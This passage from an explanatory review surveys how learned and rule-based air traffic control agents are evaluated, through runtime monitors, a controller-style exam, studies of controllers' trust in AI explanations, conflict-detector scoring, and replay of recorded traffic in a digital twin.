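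The 5% holds only if the new flight comes from the same kind of traffic as the 99. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares ways to relax this requirement. One version allows conditions to change up to a limit that the designer must specify. Another adapts to any change as results come in, but gives a slightly weaker guarantee.

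Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely over the course of a flight. If a 20-minute flight has 100 independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor that tests whether a learned barrier function behaves as its designers assumed. The monitor limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole episode, rather than at each check, by accumulating evidence and raising an alarm only when the total crosses a boundary.

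### What a live check can miss

A live check has only the flight so far, and often only the last part of it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, measured how much this matters for drone flight control. Their study concerns the settings that keep a single drone stable and on course, not separation from other aircraft. They ran two common flight control programs in simulators and checked whether each flight followed written rules for its mode. One checker used a sliding window of recent data during the flight, and the other used the complete record afterwards. The figures are the share of cases in which each agreed with human experts:

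| Flight mode | Live check | Whole-flight check |
|---|---|---|
| PX4 Orbit | 28.5% | 97.3% |
| ArduPilot Circle | 72.7% | 96.5% |
| ArduPilot Brake | 96.5% | 99.4% |
| ArduPilot Zigzag | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| ArduPilot Return to Launch | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| PX4 Hold, Land and Return | 100% | 100% |

The low figure for Orbit is partly due to the window's size. Identifying the two circling modes requires determining whether the drone repeatedly flies a circle, but a whole circle doesn't fit into the window. In most other modes, a short stretch of flight was enough, and the two checks agreed with the experts equally often. A longer window might raise the figure for Orbit.

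The same distinction probably applies to separation. A live check can detect that two aircraft are 2.9 miles apart as soon as it happens, but it can't determine whether the turn the policy has just issued will set off a domino effect, or whether an aircraft's repeated speed changes will settle down. An analyst can check both afterwards from the full record.

### The cost of false alarms

False alarms distract controllers, and people who get them frequently learn to ignore real ones. Christensen and colleagues note that TCAS II, the current version of TCAS, often raises false alerts that add to pilots' workload.

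Losses of separation are rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. *DUGM-R* required its alarm to catch at least 90% of dangerous situations and allowed it to go off in up to 25% of safe ones. Suppose one decision in 1,000 leads to a loss of separation. At those limits, 1,000 decisions would produce about 250 false alarms and 0.9 real ones. If a sector has 30 aircraft and the model makes a decision for each one every 12 seconds, that is about 37 false alarms a minute. Even at a false alarm rate of 1%, a controller would get three every two minutes. A ground robot can tolerate the 25% rate because its alarm starts an automatic recovery without interrupting anyone.

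Requiring two signals to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but it also misses more failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are also uncertain. If two independent signals each had a 5% false alarm rate, both would raise a false alarm together 0.25% of the time. If each caught 90% of real failures, both would catch the same failure 81% of the time. The robot monitor can limit false alarms using data from successful runs alone, but it can't guarantee how many failures it will catch, since that would require examples of failure.

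Whole-flight checks also raise false alarms. In the RouthSearch study, the checker sometimes treated harmless wobbles in a circular flight as faults. Partly for this reason, 26% of the settings that the tool labelled unsafe in ArduPilot's Circle mode were acceptable or unproven under its own reference test, compared with an average of 8% across the eight modes.

To show these tradeoffs, Dario and colleagues measure how much danger the monitor removes, how much remains, and how often it makes the system unavailable when nothing was wrong. DODA's results cover only the combined effect on losses of separation. For a monitor that warns controllers, engineers could count the false alarms during shadow operation, before controllers have to deal with them.

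## Controllers as examiners and as users of explanations

Researchers have asked controllers to grade software agents and to work with the agents' explanations, because counting losses of separation doesn't show whether an instruction was good practice or whether the explanation on the screen helped anyone.

### An air traffic control exam for software

NATS trains new controllers on a five-month basic course. Students work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, while staff act as the pilots. Carvell and colleagues spent a year turning the practical part of the course into an exam for software agents, called Machine Basic Training. Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like but, like students, can't see the exam exercises.

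In the exam, an agent controls traffic in three simulated runs of 30 minutes each. An instructor watches each run and writes a report, grading every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A separate certified assessor then considers the reports together and marks each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in all four:

- **Safety:** keeping aircraft apart, and making sure they would stay apart without further instructions.
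- **Controlling:** using headings, climbs and descents effectively.
- **Planning:** seeing conflicts early and preparing for them.
- **Coordination:** handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed level.

The assessor will probably overlook a small, isolated error but may fail an agent that repeats the same mistake. There is no fixed number of errors at which an agent fails.

Human students also receive grades for communication and "human factors", such as resilience after a mistake, but Carvell and colleagues left both out. Their simulator also accepts several instructions at once, which a shared radio frequency can't carry. An agent could therefore do well while issuing instructions faster than a controller could speak them.

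### How far instructors agree

Such grades are useful only if different instructors would give similar ones. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade the same 19 recordings, some of human trainees and some of agents. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64.

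These two figures are not separate pieces of evidence. For *m* instructors and no tied scores, the average Spearman correlation follows from *W*:

$$\bar r = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

With seven instructors, a *W* of 0.64 gives 0.58, almost exactly the reported correlation.

Agreement was far higher than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, but it was not close. If the scores followed a normal distribution, two instructors with a correlation of 0.59 would put a random pair of runs in the same order about 71% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. A panel would be more dependable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over *k* instructors:

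$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

For seven instructors, this gives 0.91. The exam has one instructor per run, so a close result would justify calling in more.

The instructors agreed with each other about agents as closely as they did about trainees, although an agent's unfamiliar style might have led them to disagree. They could still share a bias, because people who teach the same techniques may all mark down a safe method that differs from their own.

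### Separation maintained but not ensured

Carvell and colleagues examined two agents, neither of which is a learned model. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training materials. Falcon uses an evolutionary optimiser, which repeatedly adjusts the planned routes and levels in search of a safe and efficient solution. The assessor's grades were as follows, with "pass" for satisfactory and "fail" for unsatisfactory:

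| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon passed Coordination because its optimiser treats the agreed exit conditions as a requirement. In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their exit levels, and one missed by enough to involve two other sectors above. Its developers then changed the rules so that Hawk gave more priority to exit levels, detected conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed level.

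The Safety grades matter most to anyone who judges models by counting losses of separation. The assessors recorded no loss of separation by Falcon, but "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". They noted that Hawk had also maintained separation throughout, but listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. The agents had relied on aircraft flying as predicted, and a stronger wind or a slow response from a pilot could have brought the same aircraft too close together.

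Three runs without a loss of separation are also weak statistical evidence. They total 1.5 hours, so by the 3/*n* rule the true rate could still be as high as two losses per hour. The instructors found seven safety faults in Hawk's runs without waiting for a loss, so their judgement revealed weaknesses much sooner than counting losses would have. It can't replace the count, though, because nobody knows how many such faults would lead to a loss of separation.

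Part of this judgement could become an automatic test for learned policies. After each instruction, a tester could block all further instructions and simulate the next few minutes many times, varying the wind, the climb rates and the pilots' reaction times. The share of simulations ending in a loss of separation would measure how safe the instruction was without later corrections. D2MAV-A's near-perfect scores don't measure this, because the policy can correct each aircraft's speed every 12 seconds.

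### Processing power or method

NATS has given a different account of the first round. CANSO, the trade association for air traffic control providers, interviewed Richard Cannon, a NATS researcher and co-author of the exam study, for *Exploring the potential of AI*. He said that the developers had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon concluded that "the real issue was processing power, not the agent's method and logic".

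The published grades only partly support this. Cannon didn't name the agent, but Falcon seems more likely, because optimising many routes together takes more computation than following rules. A longer look-ahead might well have improved Falcon's Planning grade. However, Falcon passed Coordination, the competency closest to teamwork, and lost marks in Controlling because its solutions departed from the techniques the college teaches. Hawk improved after its developers changed its logic, but its Safety grade remained unsatisfactory.

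The developers could test, without buying faster computers, whether limited processing power was Falcon's main problem. They could let Falcon plan as slowly as it needs, record the run, and play the recording to instructors at normal speed, as they did in the agreement study. If Falcon still failed to ensure separation, processing power was not the main problem.

### No published exam result for a learned agent

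The teaching case *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical near-future scenario in which a Project Bluebird agent has passed Machine Basic Training and is entering a trial with live traffic. The same page mentions exams only for agents based on rules or optimisation, and presents as an open question whether a reinforcement learning agent should take the exam.

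Kent and colleagues plan to enter Agent Mallard, which is also rule-based, in the exam. Their description of the exam lists interpretability, meaning standard phrasing and logical coherence, instead of Controlling, which Carvell and colleagues list. Developers will need to use the same list to compare grades.

The practical obstacles for a learned agent seem small, because reinforcement learning agents can already train in the exam's simulator (*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, 2026). But the original D2MAV-A could not pass, because it controls only speed and so can't climb an aircraft to its exit level.

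### Thinking aloud while an agent controls traffic

An exam report comes after the run, but Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, collected judgements during the run by asking controllers to think aloud while Hawk and Falcon handled a simulated sector. When an aircraft was selected, the display circled the "relevant" traffic, meaning the other aircraft that limited what the agent could safely do with the selected one. Falcon's display also showed its planned routes. A list in the corner showed the latest instructions.

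The circles helped controllers find mistakes. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because another, flying 12 knots faster, was catching up with it. The gap was shrinking by one nautical mile every five minutes, and the controllers considered the risk negligible. In another case, Hawk kept an aircraft on assigned headings when the controllers would have let it return to its own navigation. They could see that Hawk was controlling too much, but they couldn't see why.

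Falcon's complete plans gave controllers more information but were harder to follow, and one controller called them "a lot to interpret". Seeing more of an agent's behaviour could also reduce trust. A controller described growing more negative each time an agent failed to act early on a pair of aircraft.

Procter and colleagues see this as transparency working properly, because it lets controllers decide whether an agent deserves trust. They describe their findings as preliminary, and their evidence is comments rather than counts. A follow-up could plant known errors in the agent's behaviour and count how many controllers notice them with and without the circles.

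A display like this would be harder to build for a learned policy. Falcon identifies the relevant aircraft while it plans, so the software only has to draw the circles. With D2MAV-A, the software would have to use saliency scores to estimate which aircraft are relevant. If a controller saw a circle around a harmless aircraft, the fault could lie in the policy or in the scores.

### Hamm's test of three explanations

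Hamm used human participants to test three ways of explaining reinforcement learning agents. Two were the SHAP maps and action heatmaps mentioned earlier. The third was a mixture of experts, in which readable rules show whether the agent is currently prioritising following its route or avoiding traffic.

Only the maps and heatmaps are post-hoc methods. The mixture of experts requires designers to build the agent differently from the start.

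The study had 26 participants from industry and science. Their understanding improved by 19% to 61% depending on the task, and their trust rose by 0.22. Satisfaction scores were between 0.44 and 0.63.

Hamm measured trust and satisfaction on a five-point scale. The scores were probably centred on zero, because a scale from 1 to 5 can't produce an average satisfaction of 0.44. The trust increase of 0.22 was modest, at about a twentieth of the range if scores ran from −2 to 2, or about a ninth if they ran from −1 to 1.

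The improvement in understanding is larger, but its meaning depends on how understanding was measured. Correctly predicting an agent's next action shows some understanding, while participants who agree with the statement "I understand the agent" may only feel that they do. Hamm's summary of the results gives the percentages without specifying which kind of measure produced them.

The summary also doesn't separate controllers from other participants. According to CAIML's *Workshop at industry partner Frequentis*, Hamm presented the research and interviewed experts at a workshop with Frequentis, which makes air traffic control systems. The participants from industry may therefore include engineers, who could be comfortable with a heatmap that a working controller would find distracting.

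The summary gives one trust figure for all participants and does not separate the agent's good decisions from its bad ones. An increase of 0.22 would be welcome if participants trusted the good decisions more, but worrying if they trusted every decision more because it came with a convincing picture.

### Personalised advice in Italy and Sweden

Two earlier European projects, MAHALO and ARTIMATION, studied controllers' reactions in more detail. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe MAHALO experiments with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, two of whom they excluded because of faulty data. The participants had 4 to 36 years of experience. They first resolved 36 simulated conflicts by hand, then returned four to six weeks later to work with an automated agent.

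The agent gave advice in three styles. Personal advice imitated the individual controller's solutions. There was too little data to train a reliable neural network for each controller, so the researchers constructed this advice from patterns in each one's solutions. Group advice imitated the solutions of the participants as a whole, using a neural network that had learned this style. Optimised advice was designed to avoid losses of separation with little deviation from the route, regardless of controllers' habits. For this style, a reinforcement learning program adjusted the settings of MVP, the conflict-resolution formula that Groot and colleagues used for comparison.

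Each style came with three levels of explanation. The simplest was a line showing the new heading. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the fullest also gave a written reason with the intended separation distance. Every controller saw all nine combinations for each of two conflicts.

The style of the advice affected how often controllers accepted it and how much they agreed with it. They often preferred personalised advice. The level of explanation had no strong effect, according to CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's record of the project.

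The researchers divided the controllers by how close their usual separation distance was to the one used for the optimised advice. Those whose distance was similar responded equally well or better as the explanations became fuller, and they rated the advice higher than the other group did. The explanations may therefore have helped controllers recognise advice that matched their own habits. Such advice may not be good, since a controller's usual separation distance may be larger than necessary.

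CORDIS says that a useful explanation should increase acceptance of good advice and decrease acceptance of poor advice. A study that mixes good and poor advice could therefore find no average effect even if the explanations work. MAHALO compared styles of advice and didn't include deliberately poor advice, so it couldn't test this.

### Heatmaps and storyboards in Toulouse

ARTIMATION tested explanations on 21 people in Toulouse: 11 experts, mostly instructors or former controllers, and 10 students near the end of their training. A genetic algorithm produced the advice. Like Falcon's optimiser, it improves a set of candidate solutions step by step and isn't a learned policy.

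The plain display showed only the proposed routes and instructions. The heatmap added green areas where an aircraft could safely change course and red areas where doing so would cause a conflict. The storyboard showed the solution as a sequence of pictures, along with an alternative and the last safe moment to act.

Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, asked participants how far they agreed with various statements, from 1 to 5:

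| Statement | Plain | Heatmap | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
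| I would like to use the tool in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

Participants felt they understood the reasons for a solution no better with an explanation than without one, yet they were more confident with the heatmap. This combination is worrying, but the evidence for it is weak. Nearly all the scores are multiples of one-ninth, so they probably come from nine participants rather than 21. If so, the increase in confidence could come from three people each choosing the next higher answer.

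*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) later compared the plain display with the heatmap using data from all 21 participants. Brain recordings indicated a lower mental workload with the heatmap (*p* = 0.034), and participants were more willing to use it (*p* = 0.048). The greater willingness conflicts with the earlier scores, perhaps because the mix of experts and students was different.

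Neither result is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Cartocci and colleagues tested the heatmap's effect on four measures, so a standard correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The lower workload could also mean either that the heatmap made the advice easier to check or that participants checked it less.

The interviews were less favourable to the heatmap. Experts preferred the plain solution and feared that the coloured areas would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants also thought detailed explanations would be more useful for training and planning than for live control.

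### More trust and well-placed trust

Controllers already work with imperfect tools. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two UK operations rooms and held discussions with 12 controllers. One controller said that at least half of the possible conflicts a tool flagged were never real, so the skill lay in picking out the real ones. Another considered a tool right about 90% of the time and had learned when to be cautious. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfect if controllers know where it tends to fail.

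Well-placed trust means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. A questionnaire on trust can't measure this, because it records only how much people trust the tool. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone security, used a better method. The researchers recorded each person's decision before and after seeing the AI's advice. They then measured two kinds of appropriate reliance, which are usually defined as

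$$\text{reliance on AI} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to the correct advice}}{\text{times the person was wrong and the advice correct}}$$

$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times the person kept the correct decision}}{\text{times the person was right and the advice wrong}}$$

If an explanation raises the first figure and lowers the second, people are following all advice more readily, whether or not it is correct.

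Suppose a controller receives 100 pieces of advice, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. Without explanations, the controller accepts 70 of the good pieces and 2 of the bad. With explanations, the controller accepts 85 of the good and 7 of the bad. Total acceptance rises from 72 to 92, and a questionnaire would probably show greater trust, but the controller also accepts more than three times as much bad advice.

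Self-reliance is the more important figure for safety, because accepting bad advice may cause a loss of separation, while a controller who rejects good advice can usually fall back on a safe plan of their own. In the ARTIMATION interviews, controllers, and students in particular, sometimes began to doubt themselves when the software's solution differed from their own, which suggests that self-reliance can weaken.

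Researchers could measure both figures for a learned separation policy with existing tools. They could mix failures found by a search such as MAHAST with ordinary decisions, and record each controller's own plan before showing the advice. Half the controllers would also see an explanation. The test should include cases where a surrogate tree gives a plausible reason for an action that the policy didn't choose.

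### Learning where a model fails

In interviews that Stuff published in August 2026, a UK controller recalled that colleagues were nervous when automatic conflict alerts first arrived, but soon gained confidence as they learned the few situations in which the predictions were wrong. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe how controllers learn this from their own and their colleagues' experience, their knowledge of how a tool works, and comparisons with other tools. They also learn in training never to rely on tools alone.

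This learning depends on seeing failures, and a good learned policy would rarely fail. If a policy gave dangerous advice once every 100 hours, a controller who used it for 14 hours a month, the minimum hands-on work UK controllers need to stay qualified, would encounter one such case about every seven months. A watch, the group of about 15 controllers who work the same shifts, would see about two a month between them. Controllers would therefore need to share their experience, but even then they might not see a pattern.

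Retraining could also change the situations in which the policy fails. A controller who has learned that the policy handles slow aircraft badly might keep watching for that after an update has fixed it, and miss a new weakness. Developers could reduce this risk by giving controllers examples of known failures with each new version. Short descriptions of each type of failure, like those from the grammar-based trees, would be a practical format.

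Procter and Rouncefield distinguish between an agent that controls the sector under a controller's supervision and one that only recommends actions. A controller who supervises the first kind doesn't regularly practise the full range of skills, but may need them at short notice when the agent fails. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and continuing hands-on work. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* warns that even with an advisory agent, a controller may gradually shift from controlling traffic to passively watching it.

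### Reading explanations under time pressure

The ARTIMATION participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then had 30 to 60 seconds to study each explanation, with no live aircraft to control. A working controller rarely has that long. Project Bluebird's policy with stacked turns issued an instruction every 22 seconds on average for only two airliners. Spending ten seconds on the reason for each instruction would take up 45% of the controller's time.

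Even advice without an explanation adds work. The controller still has to understand the traffic and form a plan, as CORDIS points out, and also has to read the advice and compare it with that plan. An explanation can shorten the comparison if it draws attention to something the controller overlooked. Otherwise, it gives the controller more to read while traffic is moving.

Participants in the ARTIMATION study thought explanations would be most useful on demand, especially in busy or complex situations. But controllers have the least time to request and read explanations in those situations, and a controller who has stopped questioning the advice won't request them.

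The software could also show an explanation automatically when the advice is unusual. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that explanations help most when a controller disagrees with the advice and are often unnecessary otherwise. A network like MAHALO's group model could predict what controllers would normally do, and the software could show an explanation only when the policy recommends something different. Advice that matches a common human mistake would then go unexplained. To estimate the time saved, designers could run the network and the policy on stored traffic and count how often they disagree.

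## Replaying recorded traffic and shadowing live traffic

Recorded traffic contains real winds, pilots' habits and airline procedures, so it can expose weaknesses that don't show up in simulated flights. It is also awkward to test on, because controllers had already kept the recorded aircraft apart.

### Scoring a conflict detector

A missed alert is a real conflict that the detector fails to flag. A false alert is a warning about two aircraft that would have stayed apart anyway. As with runtime monitors, false alerts can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a detector checks 100,000 pairs of aircraft, and 20 of these pairs would lose separation if nobody intervened. The detector catches 95% of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

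| | Would lose separation | Would stay apart |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 19 | 1,000 |
| No alert | 1 | 98,980 |

The detector classifies 99% of the pairs correctly, but only 19 of its 1,019 alerts are correct. A detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.98% of the pairs correctly. For half the alerts to be correct, the developers would have to cut the false alert rate from 1% to about 0.02%.

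Warning time is the time between an alert and the predicted loss of separation. Earlier warnings give the controller more options but include more false alerts, because predictions are less certain further ahead. Controllers' current automatic safety nets give up to two minutes of warning, according to SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic management research.

Testers also need to set a minimum warning time before they count missed alerts, since an alert five seconds before a loss of separation is correct but too late to be useful. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), which tests advice for traffic around an aircraft making a contingency landing, reports the share of advisories that come at least 35 seconds before the predicted conflict. Some advisories can't come that early because the conflict is already less than 35 seconds away when the landing route becomes known.

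Like a runtime monitor's risk score, a detector's probabilities should be calibrated, in this case against what would happen if nobody acted. Training can easily upset this. If developers train on equal numbers of conflicts and harmless pairs, to make up for the shortage of conflicts, the scores will be far too high in real traffic. The correction is

$$\text{odds in real traffic} = \text{odds in balanced data} \times \frac{\text{real conflicts}}{\text{real harmless pairs}}$$

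In the example above, a score of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) would correspond to a real probability of only about 0.18%.

### World2Rules and the airport surface

Most detectors give a warning without a reason. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) describes a system from Carnegie Mellon University that learns readable rules for dangerous situations on runways. One of its rules is that two aircraft are at risk of collision if one is landing on a runway that the other is crossing. When a rule matches the current traffic, it also explains the warning.

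The system learns from 300 incident reports and from recorded airport movements. A language model turns each report into simple facts, such as which aircraft was landing and on which runway. A model that can read images does the same for pictures of routine traffic. A solver called Popper then searches for rules that cover the incidents and none of the routine scenes.

Since the extracted facts contain errors, the solver first checks each report together with one routine scene and discards the pair if no rule fits both. It then adds the surviving pairs one at a time. If no set of rules fits everything accepted so far, the system removes examples from the newest pair or drops the whole pair. Finally, it deletes any rule that covers less than a fifth as many incidents as the rule that covers the most. This pruning removes accidental patterns, but it could also remove a correct rule for a rare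 and deadly kind of incident.

The final 15 rules faced 38 scenarios, 28 from real incidents and 10 that the researchers constructed. These contained 44 dangerous pairs and 44 harmless ones. The main score was F1, which combines missed and false alerts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct alerts}}{2 \times \text{correct alerts} + \text{false alerts} + \text{missed alerts}}$$

World2Rules scored 94.0%, catching 39 dangerous pairs, missing five and raising no false alerts. Running the solver once on all the data, without the step-by-step checks, scored 50.8%, which corresponds to catching only 15 pairs. Rules written directly by GPT-4o scored 70.4%, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a current language model might do much better.

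More reports helped. With only ten, World2Rules caught 16 of the 44 dangerous pairs.

There were no false alerts among the 44 harmless pairs, but with so few pairs, the true false alert rate could still be as high as about 7%. At an airport with 1,000 harmless encounters a day, that would mean up to 70 false alerts daily.

The researchers also wrote the facts for every test scenario by hand, so the score doesn't reflect any errors in converting radar positions into facts. Gadget's *AI tool takes on airport chaos* describes World2Rules as a companion to Amelia-TF, which forecasts aircraft movements at airports. Testing the two together on raw tracks would capture errors from both.

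The researchers wrote rules by hand to check that their vocabulary could express every scenario, and these rules classified all 88 pairs correctly. They didn't intend the rules as a competing method, and they may have written them with the test scenarios in view. Still, with a vocabulary of 13 terms, an expert could perhaps write the rules faster than a system could learn them. The rules describe a single moment, without speeds or distances, so they treat an aircraft ten seconds from the runway the same as one a minute away.

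### Correct warnings that look false

On 12 March 2026, a controller at John F. Kennedy Airport told an Air Canada jet to wait before crossing a runway where an EVA Air jet was landing. The crew acknowledged the instruction but started moving, and the controller stopped them just in time, according to Gadget. A warning a few seconds earlier would have been correct, but a tester who looked only for collisions in the record would have counted it as a false alert.

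The same thing happens every day in en route airspace, in less dramatic cases. Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts on recorded traffic. Sixty are for real conflicts that controllers resolved, and 40 are for aircraft that would have stayed separated anyway. All 100 look false because no aircraft lost separation in the recording.

Training a detector on recorded traffic is worse than testing it on recorded traffic. Someone always separated the converging aircraft in the records, so the detector would learn that converging aircraft are harmless.

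Models that predict flight paths can inherit this problem. In *FlowATC*, Petit, Torun and Brusset (2026) trained one on 1.15 million short stretches of recorded flight over the San Francisco Bay Area. It generates many possible continuations for an aircraft, and their spread gives the probability that the aircraft will be in each part of the sky. Petit and colleagues suggest using these probabilities to estimate the risk of conflict. But controllers were directing the recorded aircraft. If controllers habitually turn departures away from a stream of arrivals, the predicted paths will turn too, and the estimated risk will be low even where someone has to intervene to prevent a conflict.

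*Generative Short-Term Aircraft Trajectory Prediction with Conditional Flow Matching* (Figuet and colleagues) uses past flights to sort real conflicts from false ones. Today's alerts assume that each aircraft will continue in a straight line. The method treats an alert as false if past flights show that aircraft turn at that point as part of a published procedure. However, it would dismiss a real conflict if the turn was actually a controller's usual way of avoiding crossing traffic.

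### Removing the controller's instruction

An analyst can delete a controller's instruction from the record and work out where the aircraft would have gone without it. Renkhoff did this in *Identifying Potential Conflicts and Corresponding Resolutions in the Upper Airspace*, using 13 weeks of Swedish traffic from 2016 and 2017. The dataset is unusual because it includes what the controllers instructed and when.

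Renkhoff first matched manoeuvres above 20,000 feet to instructions given shortly beforehand, within 30 seconds for a turn and 100 seconds for a change of level. For a turn, the projected aircraft flies straight to the next point on its flight plan at constant speed and height. For a change of level, it follows its real route but stays at its old level. The analysis then looks ten minutes ahead for other aircraft within 10 nautical miles laterally and 1,200 feet vertically:

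| | Turns | Level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to an instruction | 877 | 12,382 |
| Potential conflict without the instruction | 161 | 4,803 |
| Instruction also increased the separation | 135 | 3,720 |

The search uses wider limits than the usual minima of 5 miles and 1,000 feet, to allow for errors in the projected path. It therefore counts two aircraft at neighbouring levels as a potential conflict, even though they are 1,000 feet apart and properly separated. If one then descends away from the other for an unrelated reason, the descent enters the dataset as a conflict resolution. This may explain part of the large gap between 3,720 and 135. Rerunning the search with a vertical limit just below 1,000 feet would show how much.

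Most recordings don't include controllers' instructions. In *A Catalogue of Deconfliction Actions Extracted from Historical ADS-B Data*, Gaume, Olive and colleagues inferred them from flight plans and ADS-B, the position signals that aircraft broadcast. They examined 78,316 flights over south-west France in four weeks of traffic and found 4,950 cases in which an aircraft in level flight temporarily left its planned route. They then projected where each aircraft would have flown if it had followed its plan, and compared how close it would have come to a neighbouring aircraft with how close it actually came.

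When the plan would have brought the aircraft within 8 miles of each other, the deviation usually increased the distance. Beyond 8 miles, it was as likely to reduce the distance as to increase it. Gaume and colleagues therefore used 8 miles as the cut-off, which left 2,352 probable conflict resolutions, or 3% of flights. Below the cut-off, the resulting separation was typically about 8 miles, regardless of the planned distance. Controllers evidently kept a margin of about 3 miles above the minimum, so a model that aims for 5.1 miles would be choosing a separation they rarely choose.

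The cut-off doesn't prove what a controller intended. If a route leads within a mile of another aircraft, almost any turn off that route will increase the distance between the two aircraft. Gaume and colleagues checked 100 of the cases by eye and found that most matched what they expected, but they call for a larger check with operational experts.

Both methods assume the aircraft would have kept to its flight plan, although Gaume and colleagues note that aircraft routinely take shortcuts. Both also leave every other aircraft on its recorded path. Renkhoff points out that if a controller turned two aircraft away from each other, restoring only one to its plan may hide the conflict.

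### When the traffic follows someone else's instructions

Replay also makes it hard to judge a resolution model's advice when the controller did something different. Suppose the model advises turning aircraft A, but the controller had told aircraft B to descend. Two minutes later, the recording shows B safely below A. The controller's instruction resolved the conflict, so the recording can't show whether the turn would have worked. Every later input to the model also comes from traffic that the controller arranged.

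The simplest remedy is to stop the replay at the model's first decision and compare it with the controller's. This avoids guessing what would have happened next, and Renkhoff suggests the Swedish dataset as a benchmark for it. The comparison assumes that the controller's choice was good and that a different choice is an error. Often several instructions would work, so a low match rate can mean either that the model is bad or that it only has a different style.

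Agreement with controllers is easier to interpret when the question is narrower. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) compares filters that pick out which aircraft matter to a given flight with controllers' own selections. In one example, the revised filter matched the controllers' selections exactly, while an older filter missed an aircraft they had selected and flagged another that was 6,700 feet away vertically and moving further away. The comparison uses controllers' judgements, so it works even though no aircraft lost separation. The same method could test a detector if controllers marked the pairs of aircraft they thought needed action.

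When the model's instruction differs from the controller's, an analyst has to simulate the traffic from that point onward to find out whether the model's instruction would have worked. The result depends on how well the simulator predicts the behaviour of real aircraft.

### Bluebird's digital twin of the airspace over London

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real system, kept up to date with data from that system. Project Bluebird's twin covers the en route airspace of the London Area Control Centre. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, the twin's records include more than 20 million flights since 2016, with radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, controllers' instructions and weather.

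The twin can mix replay and simulation. A tester chooses one or more sectors for an agent to control. Each aircraft follows its recorded track until it comes under the control of a chosen sector. The twin then simulates its response to the agent's instructions, and the aircraft stays simulated until it leaves the airspace.

The replayed aircraft can't react to what the agent does. If the agent delivers an aircraft to the next sector two minutes late, that aircraft may conflict with recorded traffic that a real controller would have moved. Testers could avoid these artificial conflicts by scoring only what happens inside the chosen sector, or by having a person control the next one, which the twin allows.

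The simulated aircraft start from BADA, EUROCONTROL's standard model of aircraft performance. Its equation for the rate of climb or descent is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{T-\Delta T}{T}\left[\frac{(F-D)\,V}{m g_0}\right] f(M)$$

where *h* is height, *F* is thrust, *D* is drag, *V* is true airspeed, *m* is mass and $g_0$ is gravity. The first fraction corrects for air temperature, and *f*(*M*) determines how much energy goes into height and how much into speed. BADA uses fixed values for each aircraft type, so it always predicts the same path from the same starting point. For descents, the twin replaces the drag with a curve learned from recorded flights:

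$$D(h) = \mu_D(h) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i(h)$$

Here $\mu_D$ is the average drag at each height, the $\phi_i$ are typical patterns of deviation from that average, and the $\alpha_i$ set the strength of each pattern. Drawing the $\alpha_i$ at random produces one plausible descent, and setting them to zero gives the twin's single best prediction. The twin models airspeed the same way, and for climbs it adjusts thrust instead of drag.

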